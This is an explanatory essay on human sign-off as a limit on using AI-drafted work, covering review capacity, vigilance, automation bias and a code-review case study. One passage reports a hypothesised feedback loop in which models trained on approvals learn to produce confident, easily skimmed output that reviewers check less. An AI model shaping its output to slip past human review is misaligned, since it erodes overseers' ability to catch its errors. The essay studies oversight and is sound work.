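# Human sign-off as a limit on the use of AI-generated work

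## What is a sign-off, and how can it limit the use of AI work?

A sign-off is a recorded approval by which a named person takes responsibility for a piece of work. Many professions depend on sign-offs. A programmer approves a colleague's change before it joins a company's main code, a radiologist signs the report on a scan, a lawyer signs a court filing, an engineer seals a drawing, and an audit partner signs the opinion on a company's accounts. Even if the work is technically complete, nobody can generally merge it, file it or build from it until it is approved.

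The person who signs is the accountable signer, whom a regulator can discipline, a client can sue or an employer can dismiss if the signed work is wrong. AI systems now draft many kinds of work that need a signature, much faster than a person can read it. They cannot replace the signer because they have no licence to lose and no money to pay damages. A person with limited time therefore still has to review and sign the drafts.

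Software has the best public counts of how much AI produces. In September 2026, AI agents drafted the initial version of more than 40% of new pull requests (code changes submitted for approval before they join the main code) on the code-hosting platform GitHub, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That came to about 110 million in the month, and the share had been 17% in March. Anthropic, which develops the AI system Claude, disclosed in a stock-market filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September, as Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reported. However, Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) pointed out that the filing does not define a "contribution" and that no third party has verified the company's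 internal metrics. Google's figure for its new code in April was 75%, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). These counts do not measure how much drafting AI does in law, medicine, engineering or audit.

### What a signature stands for

A signer checks the work against a standard and certifies it to others, so that a surgeon can act on a radiology report without rereading the scan and a bank can lend against audited accounts without recounting the stock. The signature also establishes in advance who is responsible for a mistake, which avoids a later argument about which of several contributors was at fault.

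A sign-off can serve some of these functions without the others. If a signer approves a document without opening it, nobody has done the checking that the sign-off certifies, but other people still rely on the certificate and the signer is still liable. Such a sign-off is a nominal approval. It is hard to detect because it leaves the same record as a real one.

US rules on electronic records in the food and drug industries illustrate how little a sign-off records. Under eCFR's *§ 11.50 Signature manifestations*, a signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and the meaning of the signature, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship". The stated meaning is useful because someone signing as an author promises something different from someone signing as a reviewer. But none of these entries shows how long the signer looked or what they looked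 at.

PharmTech's *Signatures*, a pharmaceutical trade column, discusses a firm that could not work out how to make the meaning of its signatures more precise. According to the column, the European guidelines ask for approval, signature and date by "appropriate and authorised persons", and the US rule is only a little more specific. A document with several signatures of uncertain meaning is arguably worse than a document with one, since each signer can assume that another has read it.

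### Approving an item, supervising a worker, certifying a process

People use "sign-off" for three arrangements that put very different demands on the signer.

In the simplest kind of sign-off, the signer reviews and approves each item, such as a scan, a filing, or a code change. The work of signing therefore grows in proportion to the number of items.

A signer can instead supervise a worker, as when a senior professional answers for a junior's work without seeing every piece of it. The senior chooses and trains the junior, limits what the junior may do alone, and reviews the difficult cases. The number of workers then matters more than the number of items, so some laws set a supervision ratio, a cap on how many workers or cases one professional may oversee at once.

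A signer can also certify a process, attesting by name that a method, under stated conditions, gives results of a stated quality. Most individual results then go out without a human reading them. The effort goes into testing the method and retesting it whenever somebody changes it, so the signer's workload hardly depends on the number of results.

The meaning of an error depends on the kind of sign-off. If an engineer approved a faulty drawing individually, the engineer missed the fault. If the engineer was supervising the person who drew it, the dispute is over whether the supervision was adequate. If the engineer certified the process that produced it, some faults may be within the tolerance the engineer declared, and the dispute is over whether the tests were sound.

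AI does not fit neatly into any of the three. Google describes engineers approving generated code, which sounds like approval of items. Anthropic's filing describes engineers who increasingly direct and review Claude's work, which is closer to supervising a worker. But supervising people works partly because a junior colleague has a career and perhaps a licence at stake, and so has reasons to stop and ask, whereas an AI agent has no such stake. Copies of one model may also share its blind spots, so a supervisor who has checked ten agents may have learned about only one. Certifying the model as a process deals with that problem, but developers replace their models every few months, and each replacement is, strictly speaking, a new process.

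### How many items a person can sign

Review capacity is the number of items a person can check to a stated standard in a given time. The arithmetic is short:

items per day = review hours per day ÷ time per item

A signer who has six hours a day for review and needs 20 minutes to check each item to a stated standard can sign 18 items a day. Without that standard there is no ceiling, because the same signer can approve 90 items at four minutes each, or several hundred at a few seconds each.

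Suppose 25 items arrive every day and the signer can review 18. The backlog grows by seven a day, so after 20 working days 140 items are waiting, which is nearly eight days' work for the signer. Reading faster helps, but even at 15 minutes an item the signer reviews only 24 a day, and the backlog still grows.

Kumari reported in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* that the number of pull requests merged into the main code on GitHub rose in September 2026 to nearly four times its level of a year earlier. If a team's intake grew fourfold, from a comfortable 15 items a day to 60, reviewing them at the old pace would take 20 hours a day. The team would need more than three full-time signers instead of one, or the one signer would have six minutes for each item. This is an illustration, not an estimate of reviewers' actual workload, because much of the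 growth comes from new projects. According to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), a Japanese summary of GitHub's annual report, about 55% of all commits (saved sets of changes) since June have gone into newly created repositories. The number of merges also doesn't show whether anybody read the code.

The time per item can also change, and it may increase. The software company JetBrains surveyed 28,945 developers for its 2026 report, and 58% said they need more time to review code or other output from AI, according to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026). In the same survey, 42% said they need more time to correct or rewrite it, though the two groups may overlap. These are self-reports, and they do not distinguish between spending longer on each item and handling more items.

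*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a preprint on governing AI output where errors do serious harm, argues that the work of responding to output grows with the number of outputs people accept, however accurate they are, so better AI does not necessarily reduce the need for human attention. In its example, AI triples the number of applications to a review agency, while better screening halves the agency's error rate. If the agency still approves a similar share of applications, harmful approvals rise by half (3 × ½ = 1.5), even though each review is more reliable. People also miss more errors when errors are rare, so accurate drafts are not necessarily quick to check.

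### Amdahl's law

The arithmetic so far concerns the signer's day. A related piece of reasoning, from computing, concerns the job as a whole. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, defended the fast single processor against designs that spread the work over many processors. The principle that now has his name is that the part of a job that does not speed up limits the whole. UMSL's *Moore's Law*, a university course page, gives the usual terms: P is the proportion of the job that can run in parallel, 1 − P is the proportion that cannot, and N is the number of processors. The speed-up is then

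S = 1 / ((1 − P) + P/N)

and as N grows it tends to 1/(1 − P).

For AI work, P is the share of a job spent making something, and N is how many times faster AI makes it. In a ten-hour job with eight hours of making and two of review, P is 0.8. If AI makes the thing four times faster, making takes two hours and the whole job takes four, a speed-up of 2.5. At ten times faster, the speed-up is about 3.6. Even if making took no time, the two hours of review would remain, so no improvement in the AI's drafting can raise the speed-up above 5.

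That is the favourable case, in which review still takes two hours. A reviewer who did not write the draft may need longer to understand it. If review grows to three hours, the work can be done at most about 3.3 times as fast (10/3), even if drafting takes no time. If review takes ten hours, AI drafting saves no time.

The formula also shows which improvements save the most time. Once AI makes drafting ten times faster, the job takes 2.8 hours. Making drafting another ten times faster cuts that to about 2.1 hours, while halving the review time instead cuts it to 1.8.

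Specialists in parallel computing have long objected to this calculation. People who get more processors usually run a bigger problem rather than the old one faster, and if the serial part stays about the same size as the problem grows, the limit matters much less. Whether this objection applies to sign-off depends on what is being signed. It mostly fails when the signer approves individual items, because each extra item needs its own review. If a job that used to take ten hours still needs two hours of review, ten hours can now yield at most five jobs. The objection holds when the signer certifies a process, because the same tests cover a thousand outputs or a million.

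Anthropic's filing allows a rough check on this. According to Business Standard, the average daily volume of code per engineer in the three months to the end of September 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average. If a colleague spent ten minutes a day reviewing an engineer's code in 2024, reviewing 45 times as much at the same pace per line would take seven and a half hours. Anthropic's engineers are unlikely to spend their whole day on review, so something else has probably changed. Software may do much of the checking (the filing mentions that Claude reviews code as well as writing it), people may read faster or skip more, or much of the code may be of a kind that nobody needs to read. The published figures do not show which of these explanations is right.

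### When more work arrives than the signer can check

There are four ways for an organisation to respond when volume passes review capacity.

If the signer keeps to the standard, work can queue. The sign-off then caps the use of AI, because drafts beyond the eighteenth each day only lengthen the queue. The organisation can hire more signers, but in the licensed professions a new signer takes years to train.

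Review can become less thorough, with the signer spending less time on each item or opening only some of them. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), an economics paper on AI and the demand for labour, gives a simple example in which machines can do 20% of the checking and people have capacity for half of the rest, so 60% of the checking gets done. If review keeps shrinking, approval eventually becomes a formality. It is easy to drift into less thorough review because output rises immediately, while the harm comes later and falls mostly on the signer.

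The signer can delegate the checking to other people or to software. Developers already do this. Use of AI-assisted code review on GitHub grew by more than 90% in a year, according to @IT. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026), a position paper on scientific publishing, calls abstaining from AI there "a strategy for certain defeat", since the number of claims keeps rising while the human capacity to check them does not. It proposes that AI run the submitted code and repeat experiments from different random starting points, but not give opinions. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that a person remains accountable, so somebody must verify the delegated check. If a machine does that too, somebody must verify the machine, until the chain reaches a human reviewer with limited hours. The argument is right about accountability but less convincing about hours, because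 the final reviewer can examine how well the checker performs instead of rereading every item. That reviewer's signature then certifies the checking process rather than each item, even if the form is worded differently.

Finally, whoever sets the requirement can change it. A regulator, court or firm may exempt low-risk items, accept a sample, raise a supervision ratio or allow certification of the process. It may also add checks. The decision is visible and can be based on evidence.

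Real organisations mix these, and the differences are easy to miss from the outside. For example, the signer with 60 items a day and time to read 18 could work in one of three offices. In the first, the signer reads 18 and approves the other 42 unread. In the second, software checks the 42 and the signer approves them based on its report. In the third, a new rule requires a signature only on the 18 riskiest items. Each signer reads 18 items, and each office releases 60 a day. In the first two offices, the signer is liable for 42 items that no human has read, and only in the second has software checked them, while in the third nobody has signed for them.

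## How much can one person check before accuracy falls?

People do not check the last item of the day as carefully as the first, although calculations of review capacity assume they do. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how people look for occasional faults in long runs of mostly sound material. They have found that attention fades over time, hurry worsens judgement, rare faults are easier to miss than common ones, and people who can see a machine's answer tend to move towards it. This research shows which working conditions make a signature less reliable, but it does not give a maximum number of items per day.

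### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, well-trained, motivated British radar operators on long flights over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more of the blips that marked German submarines as their watch went on. At the Royal Air Force's request, the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated with the Clock Test, a laboratory imitation of the task in which people watched a moving clock-like hand for an occasional double step. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, his subjects' accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. In later experiments on many other tasks, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

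A fall in detections has at least two possible causes. The watcher may have become worse at telling a signal from the background, or may have become more reluctant to report one. Signal detection theory separates the two by counting false alarms as well as hits:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here d′ is the watcher's sensitivity, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve. Suppose a reviewer first flags 90% of the faulty items and 10% of the sound ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.6. If an hour later the reviewer flags 80% of the faulty items and 4% of the sound ones, d′ is still about 2.6, and the reviewer has only become more cautious about flagging items. If the reviewer instead flags 80% of the faulty items and still 10% of the sound ones, d′ has dropped to about 2.1, and the reviewer has become worse at telling faulty items from sound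 ones.

Researchers have disagreed about why people miss more the longer they watch since 1963, when one pair blamed caution and another blamed lost sensitivity (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*). Some early investigators proposed that caution dominates when items arrive slowly and that sensitivity suffers more as they arrive faster. Klein and Feltmate add that watchers may sometimes stop paying attention altogether, which lowers both hits and false alarms and is hard to distinguish from the other two causes. The right remedy probably depends on the cause. Feedback might help a reviewer who has become too reluctant to raise queries, but it won't do much for one who needs a rest.

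It is uncertain how far these findings apply to paperwork. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts radar blips, which vanish in a moment, with medical images, which stay in view until the reader moves on. A contract stays in view too. The results for complicated displays also conflict. Researchers at the FAA, the US aviation regulator, had 48 men monitor a simulated air traffic display for two hours. They found no decline among men watching 4 or 8 targets, but a significant change over the session among those watching 16. The National Academies, however, describe experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although their detection was far from perfect throughout. The 20 to 35 minute figure is a good reason to distrust long unbroken monitoring, but a poor basis for a rule on how long someone may read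 contracts.

### Speed against accuracy

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured how time pressure affects experts' accuracy. They asked 28 pathology experts, just over half of them with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Pathologists routinely make this estimate to help decide whether a sample is fit for genetic testing. Each expert judged ten images without a time limit and ten with a 10-second countdown. The estimates were off by 13.6 percentage points on average without the limit and by 15.3 with it.

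The error was therefore about an eighth larger under pressure. The statistical support is thin. A one-sided test on these unaided estimates only just reached significance (p = 0.045), and an analysis of all the conditions together found no significant effect of time pressure. Pathologists normally make this estimate at a glance, so the ten-second limit may not have cut their time by much. Time pressure probably reduces accuracy more for work that a signer has to follow step by step, such as a calculation or a legal argument, because a reader who skips a step cannot check the ones that depend on it.

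An employer may well accept a loss of that size if it lets the signer check twice as many items, though the people who rely on the signature have no say in that decision.

### Why people miss rare errors

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner imitated airport baggage screening in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005) by having people search cluttered pictures for a target. When half the pictures contained a target, observers missed 7% of the targets. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, according to the figures in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

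Experts also miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe compared how expert mammogram readers did on the same cancers in the clinic, where cancers are rare, and in a set where cancers were common. The readers missed 30% in the clinic and 12% in the other set, according to the trade news summary *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

There are competing explanations for why people miss rare targets. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), one cause in some circumstances is that searchers who repeatedly answer "nothing there" may get into the habit of giving that answer too quickly. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of the displays, and concluded that people miss the rare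 ones mostly because their minds wander. Either explanation could apply to someone approving a long run of good AI drafts, and these runs get longer as the drafts improve.

### When a better draft leads to a worse result

Better drafts can therefore make for worse checking, and it is worth working out when the loss in checking outweighs the gain in drafting. The number of errors that get past a reviewer is

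errors let through = items × error rate × share of errors missed

Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 items with errors in 10% of them, and the signer catches 90% of the errors. Of the 100 errors, 10 get through. Now suppose the developer halves the error rate, and the signer, who finds far fewer errors, becomes less careful and catches only 60%. Then 20 of the 50 errors get through, twice as many as before.

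| Error rate | Errors in 1,000 items | Share caught | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| 5% | 50 | 80% | 10 |
| 5% | 50 | 60% | 20 |
| 1% | 10 | 0% | 10 |

At a 5% error rate, a signer who catches 80% of errors lets through as many as the diligent signer did at 10%. More generally, if the error rate halves, the released work gets worse only if the share of errors missed more than doubles. If the error rate falls to 1%, a signer who reads nothing lets through no more errors than the diligent signer did at 10%.

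The figures in this example are illustrative. The measured low-prevalence effect is usually too weak to produce the reversal alone. In Wolfe's experiment, the share of targets missed rose about fourfold, from 7% to 30%, while targets became fifty times rarer. Per 1,000 pictures, that means 35 missed targets when they were common (500 × 7%) and 3 when they were rare (10 × 30%).

The closest thing to a reversal, where people miss more rare items than common ones in total, comes from a baggage-search game that the psychologist Stephen Mitroff studied. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If items appeared at exactly those two rates, players would miss 0.8 common items and 1.1 rare ones per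 1,000 bags. But the common items appeared more often than that and the rare ones less often, so the first figure is too low and the second too high.

The released work will therefore get clearly worse only if something besides the rarity of errors lowers the signer's effort. A signer who has learned to trust the drafts may spend less time on each one. Reading 1,000 items also turns up 30 errors where it used to turn up 90, so an employer might reasonably ask whether the reading is still worth paying for.

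### Following the machine's answer

When AI helps with the checking, the reviewer often sees a proposed answer, and people tend to accept it. This tendency is called automation bias, a concept that Rosbach and colleagues credit to the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who worked in aviation. Later studies distinguish omission errors, where a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it, from commission errors, where a person acts on the system's wrong advice. For their definition, Rosbach and colleagues draw on a 2010 synthesis by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who described people treating automated suggestions as infallible and no longer looking for information themselves.

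To see how strongly this affects experts, Rosbach and colleagues brought their 28 participants back after two weeks to judge the same 20 images again, half of them against the countdown. This time the screen also showed an estimate from a working AI model that the researchers had trained. The model was highly accurate on about half the images and had substantial error rates on the rest, so the experts faced realistic mistakes.

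AI assistance reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. But it did slightly more harm than good when it changed an expert's verdict on whether a sample met the 25% tumour-cell minimum for direct DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 AI-aided estimates, an expert moved their estimate across that threshold to agree with the AI. The AI corrected the expert in 29 of these cases, but in the other 38, or 7% of all aided estimates, the expert had been right at first.

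The 7% is a share of all aided estimates, but an expert could be misled in this way only when the AI was wrong and the expert had been right, so the rate on those occasions must have been higher. Some of these estimates might have gone from right to wrong even without advice, because experts' estimates of tumour cells vary a good deal, and the experiment had no second unaided round to show how many would have. An earlier review that Rosbach and colleagues cite put such reversals at a similar rate, 6% to 11% across several medical specialties.

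The experiment also measured anchoring, the pull that a piece of information exerts on a later judgement. For each image the researchers calculated

reliance = |final − own| / (|final − AI| + |final − own|)

where "own" is the expert's estimate from the unaided round. An expert who first said 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and settled on 30% scores 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. A score of 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its answer. The average was 0.51, so the experts gave the AI about as much weight as themselves. That is not a mistake in itself, since averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is sensible. It becomes a bias when the advice is poor, and the experts moved towards the AI even where its estimate was worse than their own, though by less.

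Time pressure changed some of this and left the rest alone:

- Wrong reversals were exactly as frequent with the countdown as without it, at 19 in 280 each time.
- Reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase.
- When a wrong reversal did happen, the final estimate was further from the truth under pressure, by 27.8 points on average against 19.4. The researchers did not test this difference, and with 19 cases on each side and a wide spread it could be chance.

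Rosbach and colleagues warn that a countdown only roughly simulates the pressure of a full caseload. The unchanged frequency is therefore weak evidence that busy signers are safe, and there were also too few cases to detect a modest difference.

More experienced experts relied on the AI less, but people who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. Using the AI also raised average confidence from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale. So a signer's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have checked the work.

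The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions for labelling data. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Most sign-off systems also make objecting more work than approving, because approving takes one click and objecting means writing an explanation.

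### Losing the skill to oversee

The effects described so far concern one sitting or one decision, but an older argument is about changes over years. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skill and grasp of the situation decline. The operator is then least prepared when the system fails and a human has to step in.

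AI agents carry out many steps on a user's behalf and ask for approval along the way. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who approve these steps do less of the underlying work themselves, so their skill and critical judgement decline and they lose track of what the agent is doing. The paper argues that they then approve more readily and catch fewer mistakes. It adds that if developers treat those approvals as signs of success and train the next model on them, the model learns to produce confident, easily skimmed output that people check even less carefully.

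The evidence for these steps is uneven, but the loss of skill has some direct support. Bengio and colleagues report a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was approximately 6% lower three months after AI support was introduced, though they do not specify whether the drop is relative or in percentage points. Because the study compared results before and after, other changes in the clinic might have caused the drop. They also cite a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools rated their own critical thinking lower, but this is a correlation between two self-reports.

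The evidence that losing skill makes people worse at catching a machine's errors is indirect. The pathologists' results fit the idea, since less experienced people relied on the AI more. But those results compare different people at one time, and they measure reliance rather than errors caught. Mitchell and colleagues also rely on reports from developers who feel distant from the code they review.

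Nobody has directly shown that overseeing AI, as distinct from using it, erodes the ability to oversee. Someone who corrects drafts all day is still practising some skills, and may lose the ability to write a good draft long before the ability to spot a bad one. The last step, in which training rewards careless approval, is a hypothesis that Mitchell and colleagues call a potential feedback loop.

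Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. That is a good answer for agents, but it is less persuasive for someone signing off a finished report, whose task is much closer to judging a search result. To the objection that better explanations from the system will solve the problem, they reply that explanations help, but that users rarely study them closely and a wrong explanation can still sway the reader.

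### What keeps reviewers alert

Breaks are the best-supported way to counter fading attention. Klein and Feltmate report that Mackworth found a telephone call, a half-hour break, or telling people how well they were doing could reduce or remove the decline. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. In another early experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline, but took up roughly a tenth of the working time.

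Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's output, which should prevent anchoring, but they give no figure for the benefit. The extra work this takes varies widely between fields. A radiologist who reads a scan first does little extra work, since reading the scan is already the job. A lawyer who has to form an independent view of every point in a brief before opening the AI's draft does much of the drafting, and so loses most of the time the AI would have saved.

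Evidence conflicts on whether planting known errors among the items helps reviewers catch real ones. Planted errors make faults more common, which matters because people miss more targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect), and they also test whether the reviewer is paying attention. Wolfe's group tried seven ways of reducing this effect, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and searchers got feedback, and it also produced more false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that planted trials can reduce the effect, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they did not improve detection over double screening.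 Double screening already uses a second look, so planted errors could still be better than a single reader working without them.

Planting errors also gives the checker more to read. Raising the error rate from 1% to 10% in a batch of 1,000 items takes about 100 planted faulty items, which adds a tenth to the reading. That may not be enough, because 10% was the rare condition in the experiment by Dewis and colleagues. Reaching 50% would take about 980 planted items and nearly double the work. Somebody also has to make sure that every planted error is removed before release.

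Rewarding people for finding rare targets helps somewhat. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets carried a larger reward than the others. Rarity still affected performance more than reward did.

Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have proposed greater accountability as one remedy for automation bias, but they give no effect size. Signers are already accountable, but the threat of discipline is distant when nearly every item is sound and an error may not surface for years. Bengio and colleagues also mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation periodically tests whether its staff depend too heavily on AI. A signer who misses an error in a drill finds out within days, while there is still time to change how they work.

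## What happens to code review when AI writes most of the code?

Software is a good place to study what happens when AI produces work faster than people can approve it, because AI already writes most of the code at some companies and platforms such as GitHub log each approval. A developer who wants to change a program opens a pull request, and the developer or a routing tool picks one or more colleagues to review it. The reviewers read the changed lines and comment beside them, and the author replies or revises the code. The reviewers then approve the change, reject it or ask for another round, and somebody merges an approved change into the main code. Teams want reviewers to catch defects and to learn the code, so that more than one person can repair it later.

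For most software, no law requires a person to approve code changes. The company or project makes that rule and can change it within weeks, so code review can adapt to a large increase in AI-written code much sooner than radiology or auditing can adapt to a similar increase in AI drafts.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes today's code review as a lightweight alternative to code inspection, an older procedure with meetings and assigned roles. Michael Fagan, who developed inspection at IBM in the 1970s, recommended a pace on the order of 100 to 150 lines an hour. In a 2006 study of reviews at Cisco, SmartBear, which sells review software, reported that people who read faster than roughly 450 lines an hour usually found fewer defects per line than average. Both figures are for people reading code that other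 people wrote, and SmartBear could not count the defects that reviewers missed.

### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest record of this change. It follows a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer emailed the engineers a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for commercial AI coding tools and put no limit on their use. It gave the researchers its records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, and took no part in the analysis.

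The company hit the target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored, up from almost none.

To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer with the same developer before they began using AI tools. In simplified form, their baseline model is

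log(monthly pull requests) = developer's own level + β₁ × (uses AI this month) + β₂ × (after the target date) + error

β₁ is the change associated with using AI, and β₂ is any company-wide shift after the announcement. The 113 developers with no logged use of the tools serve as a comparison for how output would have changed without them. A stricter version estimates a separate level for each calendar month, which removes anything that affected everyone that month. In that version, a developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with use, reaching 1.46 times its old level by April 2026.

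The size of that gain is less certain than its direction. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and 36 of the 113 developers counted as non-users had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-authored. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, but neither was statistically significant at the usual threshold. He and colleagues think those methods understate a gain that builds up over months. They also call the company a near-best case, with many new repositories, where AI helped far more than in older code.

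The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the increase in number did not come just from splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in number, but someone has to review the additional changes whatever the cause.

### Where the extra review work went

Across the company, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without writing anything stayed at around 50%.

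Because the total number of pull requests tripled, the percentages alone don't show how the counts changed. The table converts the shares to counts, using 100 pull requests for the earlier period and 310 for the later one. The counts are approximate because the shares are rounded and the baseline months may not match exactly.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
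| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People did more reviewing than before. Reviews with comments rose by two thirds, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. But approvals without comment nearly tripled, and pull requests that no person reviewed rose ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled.

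A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it carefully. The change may have been clean, or automated review may already have dealt with the small points that people used to comment on. The logs don't show whether the reviewer read the change. Still, it would be odd if the reviewers suddenly had so much less to say about changes that were larger and more often new features or bug fixes.

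Three commented reviews a month is also far fewer than a person could physically manage, so reading speed is not the only limit. The average developer at the company changed about 5,200 lines a month in early 2025 and 12,500 in April 2026. If each developer had to read as many lines as they submitted, at 125 lines an hour, which is within the range Fagan recommended, they would have needed 42 hours a month in early 2025 and 100 in April 2026. Full inspection was therefore a heavy demand even before AI. At 450 lines an hour, they would have needed 12 hours a month in early 2025 and 28 in April 2026, or about six and a half hours a week by the later date.

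That last figure is achievable, since the median respondent in Newman and colleagues' survey of developers at a different company reported reviewing for 6 to 10 hours a week. But the figure allows only one reading at the fastest pace the Cisco study supports, with no time to run the code, discuss the design or wait for a second version. A company could pay for that time, but this one had set a target for merged pull requests and none for review.

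He and colleagues measured the 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge, which the slowest tenth of pull requests exceed. It climbed through 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours and then fell. For pull requests that received a human comment, the same measure peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. Overall times fell because fewer pull requests received human comments, and late in the period the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

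He and colleagues found that AI-authored pull requests also took about 20% longer from first human review to merge, and drew about 9% more human comments, than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They went through no more rounds of revision and were no less likely to get a human review. The extra time could reflect reviewers working harder to understand them, or complexity that the size adjustment misses.

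### What merge and revert rates miss

Even so, there was no obvious fall in quality. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, changes that undo an earlier change, declined slightly. He and colleagues also checked whether authors had to repair their AI-authored work soon after merging it. Within seven days of such a merge, authors were more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository, but they were also more likely to open a new feature there, by almost the same margin, so they were doing more work overall and not disproportionately more fixing.

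The researchers read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it supports little more than that. The merge rate is a weak measure of quality because reviewers decide what gets merged. If they become more lenient, the rate stays steady or rises regardless of how good the code is.

Reverts come later and are more informative, but they happen only when somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides that undoing the change is the best response. A fault produces no revert if nobody has triggered it yet, or if a developer patches it with a new change, which AI makes easy. Even if the revert rate stays constant, the number of reverts grows with the number of pull requests. At April 2026 levels of AI use, reverts per developer were 1.4 times as frequent, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests.

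Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew faster than any other kind, to 2.6 times their earlier number. Developers may have been clearing old faults at last, or repairing new ones. He et al. could not tell which, because they did not have the company's issue tracker. They also had no outage records and no measure of how hard the code had become to maintain. The changes labelled as AI may also be skewed towards safer ones, because developers chose which work to give to AI.

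Loss of understanding is the slowest harm to appear. If 99 of 310 changes go in without any colleague looking at them, fewer people know how the system works when it breaks. Neither rate would reflect this until the repair is already going badly.

### What reviewers report

Logs record who approved what, but not how reviewers experienced it. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers with heavy review loads at a large multinational software company, then surveyed a random sample of its developers in July and August 2026 and got 2,590 usable responses. The response rate was 9%, and people annoyed by review may have been more likely to respond.

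Respondents who found it hard to keep up with reviews outnumbered those who did not by 3.4 to 1. Since AI-assisted coding, 56% said keeping up had become harder, while 22% said it had become easier. Asked about thoroughness, 47% said they now more often give a less thorough review than they want to, while 19% said they do so less often. One interviewee said of colleagues, "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

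Among respondents, 49% said authors were more often unable to explain or justify a change than before, while 26% said this happened less often. When an author has not read the AI's code, the reviewer has to be the first to read it and also has to guess what the change is for. Some interviewees said that when they commented on a pull request, they got back whatever the author's AI agent produced in response. One said he used to read less closely when he knew the author wrote reliable code, but now reviews every pull request as closely as he would an intern's.

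In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found similar complaints in programmers' blog posts and Reddit threads, which they sorted with help from a language model. Two of the mechanisms they identified would make AI code harder to review per line than human code. AI code tends to look polished, which makes reviewers less wary, and reviewers can't ask anyone why it was written that way because no person formed the intention behind it. This is evidence of what programmers believe and are willing to post, and the researchers present their theory as something to test.

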